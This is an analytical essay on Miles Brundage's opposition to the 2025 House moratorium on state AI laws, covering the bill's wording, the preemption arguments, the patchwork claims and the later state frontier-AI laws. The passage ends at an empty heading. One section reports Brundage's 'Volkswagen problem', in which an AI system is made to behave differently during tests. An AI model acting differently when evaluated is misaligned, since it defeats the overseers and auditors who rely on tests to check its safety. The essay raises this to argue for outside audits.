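# Miles Brundage's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

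## What the moratorium would have done, and who Miles Brundage is

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at artificial intelligence. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI the previous October, opposed this moratorium. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

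The states mattered because Congress had written almost no substantive AI rules of its own. Frazier and Thierer (2025), two supporters of the moratorium, write in their question-and-answer guide *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were introduced in the first five months of 2025, nearly all of them in state legislatures. Far fewer had become law, but the House text covered those too.

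### Brundage's work

Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, first as a research scientist on the policy team, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior advisor for AGI readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage uses "ready for AGI" as shorthand for being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely and beneficially. In that last role, Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company was ready and whether the world was ready, including through regulation of OpenAI and its competitors. Brundage's teams also started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders test a model for dangerous behaviour, and led the work on its first system cards, which describe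 a model's testing and risks.

Before joining OpenAI, Brundage did a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University, held a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and worked for a time at the US Department of Energy.

Brundage's departure from OpenAI became public on Wednesday, 23 October 2024, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). Brundage said he had too little time for research that seemed important, faced limits on what he could publish as an OpenAI employee, and wanted to be less biased, and to appear less biased, on questions where the company had money at stake. He planned to do AI policy research and advocacy from a nonprofit.

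That nonprofit is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage cofounded in 2025 and launched publicly on 15 January 2026, the day Fortune (2026) reported on it. It works on outside auditing of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. An auditor gets secure access to non-public information, checks whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and evaluates its systems and practices against a standard. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a think tank that aims to make such audits effective and universal, not mainly to conduct them itself. He is AVERI's executive director and a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), according to his IFP profile, *Miles Brundage*.

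Neither of Brundage's two essays makes an argument about the moratorium. The first came out about seven months before the House vote, and the second, written half a year after the Senate vote, does not mention the moratorium.

### Preemption, with and without a federal rule

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution puts valid federal law above state law. When a federal statute displaces state law, it is called preemption, and when the statute does so explicitly, it is called express preemption. Frazier and Thierer classify the moratorium as express preemption, which is correct under the legal definition.

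Preemption covers quite different policies, though. Congress can replace state laws with a national rule, so that companies have one set of duties instead of many, or it can block state laws without replacing them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists broadcast media, aviation, copyright, product labeling and medical device safety as fields where Congress overrode the states and supplied federal rules instead. The moratorium supplied no such rules and, as Hung (2026) points out in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, gave no agency the job of writing them. An essay in AI Frontiers calls the proposal "a prohibition, not preemption". That is too strong as a statement of law, but most of the later argument depended on the difference between replacing state laws and only blocking them.

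Frazier and Thierer reply that Congress had preempted state laws before without replacing them with federal rules. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred state rules that would keep any company from offering telecommunications service, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 banned discriminatory state taxes on electronic commerce. In both cases, they write, Congress left the field mostly open and relied on existing law. Both laws are real but loose precedents for the House proposal. The 1996 act left a federal regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, in charge of the industry. The 1998 act, as the AI Frontiers essay notes, began as a three-year ban on one narrow kind of tax. The House proposal covered a whole technology for ten years. Congress and federal agencies could still have written AI rules during that time, but the proposal didn't require them to.

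### Section 43201(c), clause by clause

The moratorium was part of Section 43201 of *HR 1* in the U.S. House of Representatives, the tax and spending package that its backers called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The section first gives the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until the end of September 2034, to modernize federal information technology with commercial AI and automation. The moratorium itself is in subsection (c), and its operative sentence has four parts.

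The moratorium would have applied to any state "or political subdivision thereof", which includes counties and cities. None of them could have tried to "enforce" AI laws, though legislatures could have kept passing them. The text did not distinguish between old and new laws, so existing statutes would also have been unenforceable. They would not have been repealed, so on a natural reading a state could have resumed enforcing them once the moratorium ended.

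The third part is the kind of law covered, which is any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The reference to interstate commerce was added late. Tech Policy Press, which tracked the text, shows a committee version without it. The last part is the term of ten years from enactment. The rest of HR 1 became law on 4 July 2025, so a ban enacted with it would have run until July 2035.

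The bill defines its terms broadly. It takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. An AI model is a software component that implements AI and turns defined inputs into outputs. An AI system is any tool, hardware or data system that runs even partly on AI, so a product with one AI feature would seem to qualify. An automated decision system need not involve AI in the everyday sense. The term covers computation based on machine learning, ordinary statistics or data analytics if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and serves "to materially influence or replace human decision making", so an old-fashioned statistical credit score arguably qualifies.

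Then come the exceptions, and here the drafting gets awkward. Paragraph (2)(A) protects a law with these features:

- its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy it, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning so as to ease its adoption;
- it places no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes and so on) unless federal law imposes the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on non-AI systems that do a comparable job;
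- it charges no fee or bond unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable systems.

Frazier and Thierer present these as separate ways for a law to survive, but the House text joins them with "and". Read literally, the text would require a law to meet all of them, and the primary purpose of an ordinary consumer protection statute is not to promote AI. Such a statute could still have survived if a court decided that it did not "regulate" AI, but that would have been less secure than an express exception.

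Paragraph (2)(B) was a separate, simpler exception that let states enforce any provision "to the extent that" violating it "carries a criminal penalty". Frazier and Thierer omit it from their list, but its effect would have been considerable. A 2025 Virginia law makes it a crime to use synthetic media for fraud or defamation, and also lets the person depicted sue for damages. Under the House text, Virginia could still have enforced the criminal part, but the right to sue was in doubt. A legislature that wanted to keep an AI rule in force would have had a reason to make violating it a crime.

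### Three laws under the text

*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the most systematic test of the wording. It assesses whether the moratorium would have voided sixteen enacted state laws, and rates that outcome as likely for six, possible for eight and unlikely for two. These ratings are one analyst's predictions about how courts would read an untested text, and the analyst's employer opposed the proposal. However, the paper gives its reasoning for each law, so readers can check it against the clauses above.

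Haykel rates Colorado's AI Act, enacted in May 2024, as likely void under the moratorium, and it is hard to see a reading of Section 43201(c) that would save it. The act requires developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it requires impact assessments and risk management policies. These requirements apply specifically to AI, and the bill's list of forbidden requirements includes documentation and civil liability.

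Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) is a harder case. Passed in March 2024 with a Republican lead sponsor, it extends the state's right of publicity to bar anyone from using a person's name, likeness, voice or image in AI-generated content without permission. Its obvious target is voice cloning. Haykel rates it only possibly void, because the answer depends on what a court takes the "law" to be. The 2024 act on its own burdens AI specifically and looks vulnerable to the moratorium, but as an amendment to an older statute that protects people's identities against anyone, it looks more like the closing of a loophole in a generally applicable law. Haykel expected litigation but did not predict the outcome.

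New York's RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act, aimed at developers of frontier models, was still a bill when the House voted. Haykel lists it among the measures that both the House text and a June version from the Senate Commerce Committee would curb, because it would place design, documentation or performance requirements on the most advanced AI. Frazier and Thierer also cite it as an example of what the moratorium was meant to address, warning that RAISE and an Illinois bill would together subject developers to bespoke reporting and regular external audits. Under the moratorium, New York could still have passed the bill but could not have enforced it. RAISE had become law by April 2026, when Brundage discussed its weaknesses on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast (Rozenshtein and Brundage 2026).

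So the moratorium would have barred states from requiring outside audits of frontier developers, a policy area Brundage has since worked on full-time.

### Where the lawyers disagreed

Nobody seriously doubted that laws written about AI were covered. The dispute was over laws written about something else that happen to touch it.

Frazier and Thierer read the text narrowly, as covering laws that single out AI but not general laws on fraud, discrimination, product defects, privacy and data security. They concede that the bill never defines "regulating". They argue that when a statute is ambiguous, courts may apply the presumption against preemption. Under this rule, federal law displaces the states' traditional powers only if Congress clearly meant it to. They admit that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies to express preemption.

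Haykel thinks the plain wording covers more, possibly including laws on AI's developers, uses and outputs, and laws on algorithms that few people would call AI, such as New York's limits on addictive social media feeds for children. Haykel grants that such laws do not look like the intended target and that a court might limit the ban to statutes whose title or main focus is AI, but finds that reading at odds with the text. Haykel considers a California law and a New Hampshire law fairly safe because they govern state agencies' own use of AI and so do not seem to involve interstate commerce.

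The two sides are closer than this suggests. The Texas privacy statute of 2023, for example, lets people opt out of automated profiling that feeds into significant decisions about them, among many other things. Haykel considers the statute possibly void because of the opt-out. Frazier and Thierer say that general privacy laws would stand, but that a provision binding only AI tools "could be preempted". Both positions put the opt-out at risk, and they differ mainly on how much of the rest of the statute would be preempted too. I would favour neither outright, because the word "and" in the exceptions supports the broad interpretation and the presumption supports the narrow one. Courts would have had to settle the question state by state during the ten-year moratorium.

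### How the provision got through the House

The moratorium was in a budget bill because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, while budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills on spending, revenue and the debt limit, needs only a simple majority. However, the Byrd rule lets senators strike "extraneous" matter from a reconciliation bill, including provisions that have no effect on the budget or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to some other aim. The Senate parliamentarian advises on what counts as extraneous, and keeping an extraneous provision takes 60 votes, which removes the advantage of using reconciliation. A ban on enforcing state law is not obviously a budget item, but supporters pointed to the $500 million for federal AI systems in the same section and argued that a uniform national market would raise tax revenue.

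The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its portion of the package on 13 May 2025, according to Tech Policy Press, or 14 May, according to Frazier and Thierer. The full House passed HR 1 on 22 May. The vote was 215 to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The package also covered taxes, immigration and health care, and members voted largely along party lines, so the count is poor evidence of what the House thought about AI.

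## Brundage's reasons for opposing the moratorium

No statement by Brundage about the moratorium from before the Senate vote has been found, though he may have made one on X, on a podcast or in a signed letter. His opposition in the weeks before the vote and his reasons for it are therefore inferences from other things he published.

Brundage published four essays in *Miles's Substack* between mid-May 2025, when the House committee approved the moratorium, and 19 June. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, published on 18 May, four days before the House vote, he argued that policymakers should examine whole companies and not only individual AI systems. In *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid*, published on 7 June, he wrote about how AI capabilities grow and spread. By then, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee had rewritten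 the provision so that states would have to comply with the moratorium to get money from BEAD, the federal broadband program. Brundage published an essay on Iran and the limits of international AI inspections on 18 June, and one on the basic requirements of frontier AI governance on 19 June.

The essays of 18 May, 7 June and 19 June do not mention the moratorium. All four predate the late compromise that cut its term from ten years to five.

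### The federal law Brundage wanted

Brundage came closest to the subject on 19 June, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*. He wrote that governing frontier AI takes detailed standards for what counts as safe and secure enough, incentives for developers to meet them, and evidence that they do. His preferred incentive was a federal statute that would fine companies for violating a specific set of standards and encourage them to report mistakes honestly. He called this "preferable over a patchwork of US state policies" and better than relying too much on the European Union to set rules for American companies.

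Brundage used the word "patchwork," as the moratorium's supporters did, but he was comparing a federal law with many state laws. The moratorium would have suspended the state laws without supplying a federal one. He did not say how he ranked a patchwork against having no AI-specific rules at all, which is the comparison that matters for the moratorium.

Brundage wanted Congress to draw on lessons from state and EU efforts, which may help explain his opposition, since it is hard to learn much from a law that nobody may enforce. He had also helped with state-level work that spring. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Reuel, Spence et al., 2025) lists him among the reviewers of its March draft, which a working group prepared in consultation with the state's governor. His review does not show that he endorsed the draft, and it is even weaker evidence of his views on whether Congress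 should override California.

It is also unclear whether Brundage would have accepted preemption as part of a federal framework. A federal statute with fines can replace state rules or add to them, and he did not choose between the two. My best guess is that he would have given up at least some state rules in exchange for a federal law with real penalties, but not without getting something in return.

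Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took roughly that position in public. He sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Amodei wrote that without a plan for federal action, the moratorium would leave the states unable to act and the country with no national policy. Brundage's stated preferences fit this view well, but they would also fit the view of someone who hoped that a moratorium would push Congress to write the federal law sooner, so the June essay does not show whether he held it.

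### Speed and the ten-year term

The argument that ten years was too long needs four premises:

1. The capabilities of frontier AI will grow a great deal before 2035.
2. As they grow, governments will need to place new duties on developers.
3. Congress may not impose those duties in time.
4. The moratorium would stop states from enforcing duties of their own.

If all four are true, the moratorium could leave the public without rules during the years when it most needs them.

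Brundage had published versions of the claims about capabilities and duties. In the May essay, he wrote that the best case for a system's safety was often an "inability argument", meaning that the system is not clever enough to do anything very dangerous. He thought this argument would not hold much longer. He expected frontier systems to soon make novel biological attacks much easier, and wrote that "urgent action is needed". In June, he warned against waiting for a milestone before taking AI seriously, because capability accumulates in small steps and no single moment will mark the arrival of AGI.

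A more specific date comes second-hand from Zvi Mowshowitz, who named Brundage in his weekly AI newsletter (*AI #123*) as someone who expected things "to likely get crazy in 2027". "Crazy" is vague, and given what Brundage had written about milestones, it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast that AGI would arrive that year. Mowshowitz added that even most fast forecasts gave much less than a 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2027. If Brundage did expect upheaval that early, the House moratorium would still have had about eight years left at that point, and even the five-year version would have lasted until 2030.

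Brundage's argument depends mostly on the premise that Congress would not act promptly. If it does, a ban on state rules does little harm, however fast AI moves, and the moratorium left Congress free to act. In his essays, Brundage gives reasons to act quickly but does not forecast what Congress would do.

One of Brundage's own points implies a limit to what state rules could achieve. He considered it unsustainable to rely on the safeguards of a few frontier companies, because dangerous capabilities would soon spread to other developers, some of them reckless or malicious. His answer was, in part, to make society more resistant to AI misuse. States could have done much of that under the moratorium, since securing a water utility or preparing hospitals for an epidemic does not regulate AI.

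Mowshowitz did apply the argument from speed to the moratorium. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, he considered the cut to five years good news because a shorter ban was more likely to expire "before our fate is sealed".

### Outside checks on developers

The strongest link between Brundage's published views and the moratorium is his distrust of AI companies' safety claims that outsiders cannot check. In the May essay, he described "the Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker's emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests. A developer with enough to gain could make an AI system do the same, and more testing might not expose it. Inspectors would also have to read the company's internal documents, interview its staff and examine the pressures on its engineers.

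Brundage had other reasons for focusing on companies. A developer can create risks by using a powerful model only internally, for instance to help build the next one, and a review that starts with a product launch would miss those risks. Company policies also change less often than products. By his count, no leading developer had publicly updated its main safety policy more than four times, while each had launched more than four systems over the same period.

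In the June essay, Brundage turned this into a list of evidence that developers should provide. He wanted them to publish what they safely could, submit to outside assessment, and protect whistleblowers. Outside assessment could range from tests through an ordinary product interface to full audits covering training data and internal documents. After the vote, Brundage (2026), the corresponding author of a multi-author paper on auditing, argued that people outside the leading companies still had no dependable way to check those companies' claims about safety and security.

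This reasoning supports an argument against the moratorium, though Brundage did not make that argument in these essays. If a developer's word is not enough, someone must be able to demand evidence. New York's legislature had just tried to do so with the RAISE Act, which both chambers passed in June. According to Obsolete, the act would require safety testing and risk assessments. The moratorium would have blocked states from demanding evidence this way.

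How much that loss matters depends on whether the other ways would have been enough. Brundage listed several, including insurers' criteria, investors' checks before large deals, and the purchasing rules of companies and governments. He added that a person could accept his framework and still prefer rewards to fines, or private pressure to public pressure. The moratorium would not have restricted private pressure, and Congress could still have required audits, so developers would not necessarily have been left without outside checks. But Brundage wanted several independent sources of pressure at once, partly so that industry could not capture the whole system, and by that standard losing the states would have been a real setback.

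### Arguments that other opponents made

The three governance essays do not include the complaint that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state rules, though the complaint fits Brundage's preference for a federal law. Mowshowitz credits Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, with the principle behind it, which is that if Congress cannot do the job, it should not stop others from doing it. He cites Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, for the premise that Congress probably would not meaningfully regulate AI.

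The argument depends on that premise, and there was some evidence for it. According to Obsolete, California state senator Scott Wiener pointed out that his state had passed a data privacy law in 2018 despite industry warnings about a patchwork, and that six years later Congress still had not passed a national one. One precedent from a neighbouring field does not prove much, but the parallel is close. Jay Obernolte, a leading House supporter of the moratorium, also told a technology conference in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

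Mowshowitz also made an argument that does not assume Congress is hopeless. Congress can override a state law after it passes, and the moratorium itself would have covered laws already in force. So Congress could have waited until a state law caused trouble or a federal replacement was ready. I find this hard to answer, unless state laws would do lasting damage before Congress could react.

Brundage cited the EU's AI Act as an example of a framework already taking shape, with penalties tied to company income and a code of practice to supply the standards, so he could not have argued without qualification that the states were the only active source of frontier AI rules. That claim is more plausible within the United States, but the states were not producing many such rules either. Steven Adler, whose analysis thezvi quotes, found that roughly 40% of the 1,000 or more supposed state AI bills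 were not really about AI. Of those that were, about 90% seemed to place no specific requirements on developers. Adler would have been surprised if more than about 40 proposed bills a year mattered for frontier development, and he expected most of those to fail. His findings weaken the claim that states were busily regulating frontier AI, though a single law in a large state can still change what a developer does everywhere.

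Finally, some opponents thought a budget bill was the wrong place for the moratorium. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbied against it for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told Obsolete that preemption was "so very clearly a policy proposal" that he had doubted it could survive the Byrd rule. This prediction about Senate procedure becomes an objection only if one adds that Congress should debate and vote on so large a change separately, and even a firm believer in preemption could agree with that. The closest Brundage's essays come to this objection is a June remark about using an "expertise-heavy process" to keep safety standards up to date, which is not about Senate budget procedure.

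## The case for preemption, and where the two sides part

Supporters of preemption argue that a company that puts a chatbot online has customers in every state at once, so if the states regulate it differently, the company must satisfy all of them or pull out of some. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the center-right R Street Institute, had proposed a moratorium in 2024, according to the American Enterprise Institute. When the House took up the idea, Thierer warned that fifty different sets of rules "would crush homegrown innovation", in an email reproduced in the R Street Institute's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation*. He also said the country "desperately needed" a national framework.

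Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, called the Senate version a "reasonable investment in American innovation and jobs". His committee collected statements from allies in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, and many of these allies pointed to the cost to small firms. A large company can pay lawyers to follow fifty statutes, they argued, but a startup on what the American Innovators Network called "a paper-thin budget" cannot. This is plausible, since much of the cost of reading and following a law is the same whatever a firm's size, but none of the statements includes an estimate of that cost.

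Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, worried more about the power of large states. A developer usually trains one model and offers it everywhere, so California's rules on training affect people in Ohio who never voted for them. In testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2025, he argued that laboratories cannot afford fifty training runs, each of which may last months (Frazier 2025, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*).

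Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI educator, made the remaining argument for the moratorium just after it failed. In *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*, Ng (2025) argued that while a technology is new, few people can check what companies claim about it, and some firms use exaggerated fears to win rules that hurt open-source competitors. In his view, legislators eventually learn better, and a moratorium would have held off bad laws until then.

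Ng's examples partly weaken his case for a moratorium. With none in force, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the 2024 frontier AI safety bill Ng disliked most, and Texas legislators heavily cut back their AI bill before it became law. Ng also conceded that a blanket ten-year moratorium was perhaps "a step too far" and suggested a two-year one covering only the most problematic proposals.

### Brundage and the supporters

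There is no known public exchange about the moratorium between Brundage and Thierer, Frazier, Cruz, Ng or Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser who favours preemption. Ng's concession about the ten-year term was not a reply to Brundage. Brundage did discuss RAISE on Lawfare's podcast with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who had earlier supported preemption. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), Rozenshtein and Ball argued that regulating AI models themselves is a federal job.

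The two sides' published positions are closer than the fight over the moratorium suggests. Brundage preferred a federal statute to a patchwork of state policies, Thierer wanted a national framework, and Frazier would leave regulation of frontier model development to Congress. One disagreement is over what states should be allowed to do until Congress acts.

Both sides preferred federal law, but they would probably also disagree about what it should contain. Brundage wanted detailed standards, backed by fines and outside checks. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, told the same House subcommittee as Frazier that states were importing "European-style technocratic regulatory policies". He might well have said the same of the statute Brundage wanted.

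### The weight of the patchwork

Thierer's evidence for the patchwork was the count of more than 1,000 state AI bills. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, took that number apart in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* (2025). His percentages shrink it quickly:

| Step | Adler's estimate | Left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop bills not really about AI | about 40% | 600 |
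| Drop bills with no specific requirements for AI developers | about 90% of the rest | 60 |
| Drop bills that never become law | about 80% | 12 |

Adler's headline figure of at most 40 or so relevant proposals a year is a judgement rather than a result of these steps. If 80% of those 40 also fail, eight become law.

That last multiplication is shaky. The 80% is a failure rate for state bills in general, and bills that put duties on powerful companies may fail more or less often. The result also covers only one year, and eight new laws a year would add up to 80 over a ten-year moratorium, assuming no repeals. Nor does the count measure how much each law matters, and thezvi remarked about the figure of eight that even one bill "can be a big something".

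A more serious limit is that Adler counted only duties on AI developers, while the moratorium also covered rules for businesses that use AI, such as an employer that screens job applicants with software. Many of the small firms in Cruz's list of supporters' statements use AI rather than develop it, so Adler's count is a weak answer to a retailer's complaint about hiring rules.

Other counts support the frontier part of his conclusion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classifies 2.9% of state AI bills as frontier or foundation model bills. That share of 1,000 bills would be 29, which is near Adler's 40, though the two counts cover different sets of bills. Ball, who had good reason to stress the burden, said only a few dozen of the 1,000 were substantive regulations, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

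Counts of enacted laws vary more, because people disagree about what counts as an AI law. Axios (2025) cited a tally of more than 75 measures enacted in 26 states by late May 2025. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) gives 150 for all of 2025, citing a Stanford report. The Institute for Family Studies examined 276 enacted bills, but its set includes state budgets that fund AI research, and that funding gives companies nothing to comply with.

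The patchwork argument also assumes that state laws differ, and supporters had little evidence that they did. An AI Frontiers essay published a week before the Senate vote said there was no known clear case of a company being unable to obey two states' AI laws at once. It acknowledged that compliance costs added up and fell harder on smaller firms. Axios found many states copying one another. Even a Lawfare essay that argued for preemption described lawmakers from more than 45 states working together on a uniform law against AI discrimination.

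That essay objected to the uniform law anyway, because it would treat new AI products as guilty until proven innocent. Its main complaint would still have applied if all fifty states had ended the patchwork by passing the law word for word. Some supporters of preemption, then, objected at least as much to what the states wanted to require as to the number of different versions.

Supporters of the moratorium had a fair point about the content of Colorado's law. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act and then backed the moratorium, saying that a state-by-state approach would leave consumers worse off. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Colorado later replaced the act before it took effect, after a federal lawsuit and a court order that paused enforcement. Supporters can cite this as proof that the law was bad. Opponents can answer that the state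 and the courts dealt with it without suspending every other state's AI laws.

### A pause and what Congress would do with it

Many supporters presented the moratorium as a step towards federal rules. The Consumer Technology Association said it would give Congress "the space" to write a national framework. The National Retail Federation granted that there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI", but wanted enforcement suspended while Congress set standards. In the same collection of statements, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute called the moratorium a compromise that prioritized getting regulation right over getting it quickly.

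Congress can override state laws at any time, so the argument for a pause has to be about politics. Perhaps members legislate more carefully when they are not trying to act before fifty states do. But a pause would also weaken companies' incentive to accept federal regulation. While state laws are in force, a company that dislikes them has a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single set of rules. Under the moratorium, it would already have had relief from state AI rules and could have opposed any federal bill until the moratorium expired without losing that relief.

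In a New York Times essay on 5 June 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a way to deal with both problems. He argued that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze (Edwards, *In 10 years, all bets are off*, 2025). Instead, he proposed a federal transparency standard requiring frontier developers to disclose how they test their models and guard against serious risks. A more detailed version from Anthropic covered only the largest developers and was meant for federal, state or international use, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Amodei's plan would have given Congress a modest rule to pass at once and information to help it decide whether more was needed.

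Four months later, Ball joined a similar rule to a limited form of preemption. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, his October 2025 proposal, has these parts:

- Developers that spend heavily on AI research would disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks.
- Developers of widely used language models would publish a "model spec", a document setting out how they intend their models to behave, and explain any changes they make for children.
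- For three years, states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health.
- General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply, as would the common law, under which people can sue over harm.

The limit on the states would lapse after three years, while the federal disclosure rules would stay. This reverses the House design, which restricted the states first and left open whether Congress would act later. Ball called the disclosure duties a modest concession for three years of preemption, which comes close to admitting that the House had offered the public nothing in exchange. He also granted that preemption works best where people agree on the right rules, and that they did not agree on the rules for AI.

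Brundage could have accepted much of this and still found it too weak. Ball would have developers assess their own risks and publish the results, because he thinks government instructions on how to reduce those risks would probably do more harm than good. Brundage's Volkswagen problem is that a company's own account may not be reliable, and Ball's summary does not provide for outside audits.

Delay also carries a risk that Ng does not address. Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, warned in mid-2025 that there was only a short time to pass a sensible federal law before an accident or misuse produced a hasty and probably bad one. An essay in Lawfare replying to Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball makes a related point about state bills. It accepts many of their criticisms of RAISE and SB 1047 but argues that such bills are far better than the average AI bill, so defeating them is likely to lead to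 worse law or none. Ng assumed that legislators would use the moratorium to learn, but they might instead have spent it on other things and then legislated in a panic.

Events after the vote partly support each side. States kept passing laws, and in June 2026 two House members, one from each party, circulated a draft that would turn the New York, Illinois and California approach into federal law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. State action did not stop Congress from working on a federal rule, and it supplied much of the draft's text. But no federal statute had followed by November 2026, when Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* still discussed AI legislation as a task for the incoming Congress. We can't know what Congress would have done under a moratorium, but the claim that it needed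 one to start drafting looks wrong.

### State rules for frontier models

Frazier's position does not depend on how many state laws there are. He would let states regulate how people use AI within their borders and encourage them to police deceptive practices, but he considers the development of frontier models "a national undertaking". Such models may help someone build a biological weapon, and a pathogen released in one state will not stay there. Brundage shared that worry, so the two may differ little on this point.

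Frazier goes further, arguing that the Constitution already leaves the matter to the federal government and that states do not gain authority over it when Congress fails to act. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from animals raised in certain conditions, although most of the farmers affected lived elsewhere. Frazier replies that the pork law did not force those farmers to change their whole production process, whereas training a model to satisfy one state changes it for users everywhere. The distinction is real, but no court had accepted it for frontier AI when he testified. If the Constitution plainly barred such laws, companies could have challenged them in court without a moratorium.

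The argument from training also depends on what a state requires. New York's original RAISE bill would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, which could have forced a developer to change the model itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned in July that dramatically different state approaches to frontier AI could create the patchwork that industry feared.

Three states have enacted similar laws on frontier AI. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and a revised version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely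 mirroring the other two. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe, and report serious incidents to the state.

*Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey's October 2026 comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. By contrast, Rinehart, at the same institute, had backed suspending state AI rules the year before.

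The laws do differ in places. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. California and New York ask developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators, but Illinois requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. Different agencies also administer the laws, and KPMG notes that officials in both California and New York are responsible for updating definitions, so rules that match today could later differ.

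None of these differences is strictly a conflict. A company can meet the shortest deadline that applies, write one framework that covers all three laws, and pay for the Illinois audit, all without a second training run. The laws also place their heaviest duties on large developers rather than startups. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

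But Frazier objected precisely to a few states setting a de facto national standard. A developer that wants to do business in Illinois must now undergo an audit that Congress never voted for, and any benefit or burden will reach customers in the other 49 states. The similarity of the state laws addresses the complaint about a patchwork, but not this objection. In Illinois's defense, an audit imposes much less on outsiders than a ban on releasing a model would, and Congress remains free to replace the audit requirement.

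The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* predicts that the audits will produce inconsistent and even meaningless results without a trusted framework for evaluation. Brundage, who wants effective audits, also thinks they need detailed standards, but he sees this as a reason to write the standards. The same article quotes Daniel Didech, the Democrat who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, as telling NBC News, "The states shouldn't be doing this." Like Frazier, Didech wanted a federal approach to catastrophic risks, but he was not willing to leave Illinois without a law until Congress passed one.

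## How the Senate struck the provision, and what followed

When HR 1 reached the Senate, few people expected the moratorium to survive the Byrd rule. In early June 2025, the Commerce Committee tried to satisfy the rule by making compliance with the moratorium a condition of BEAD money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who followed the text closely, told Transformer that the new appropriation was "a fig leaf", though he thought the case against this version was weaker than that against the House text. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, noticed that the committee's bill also still contained the original moratorium, and asked whether that was a drafting error.

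### The broadband condition

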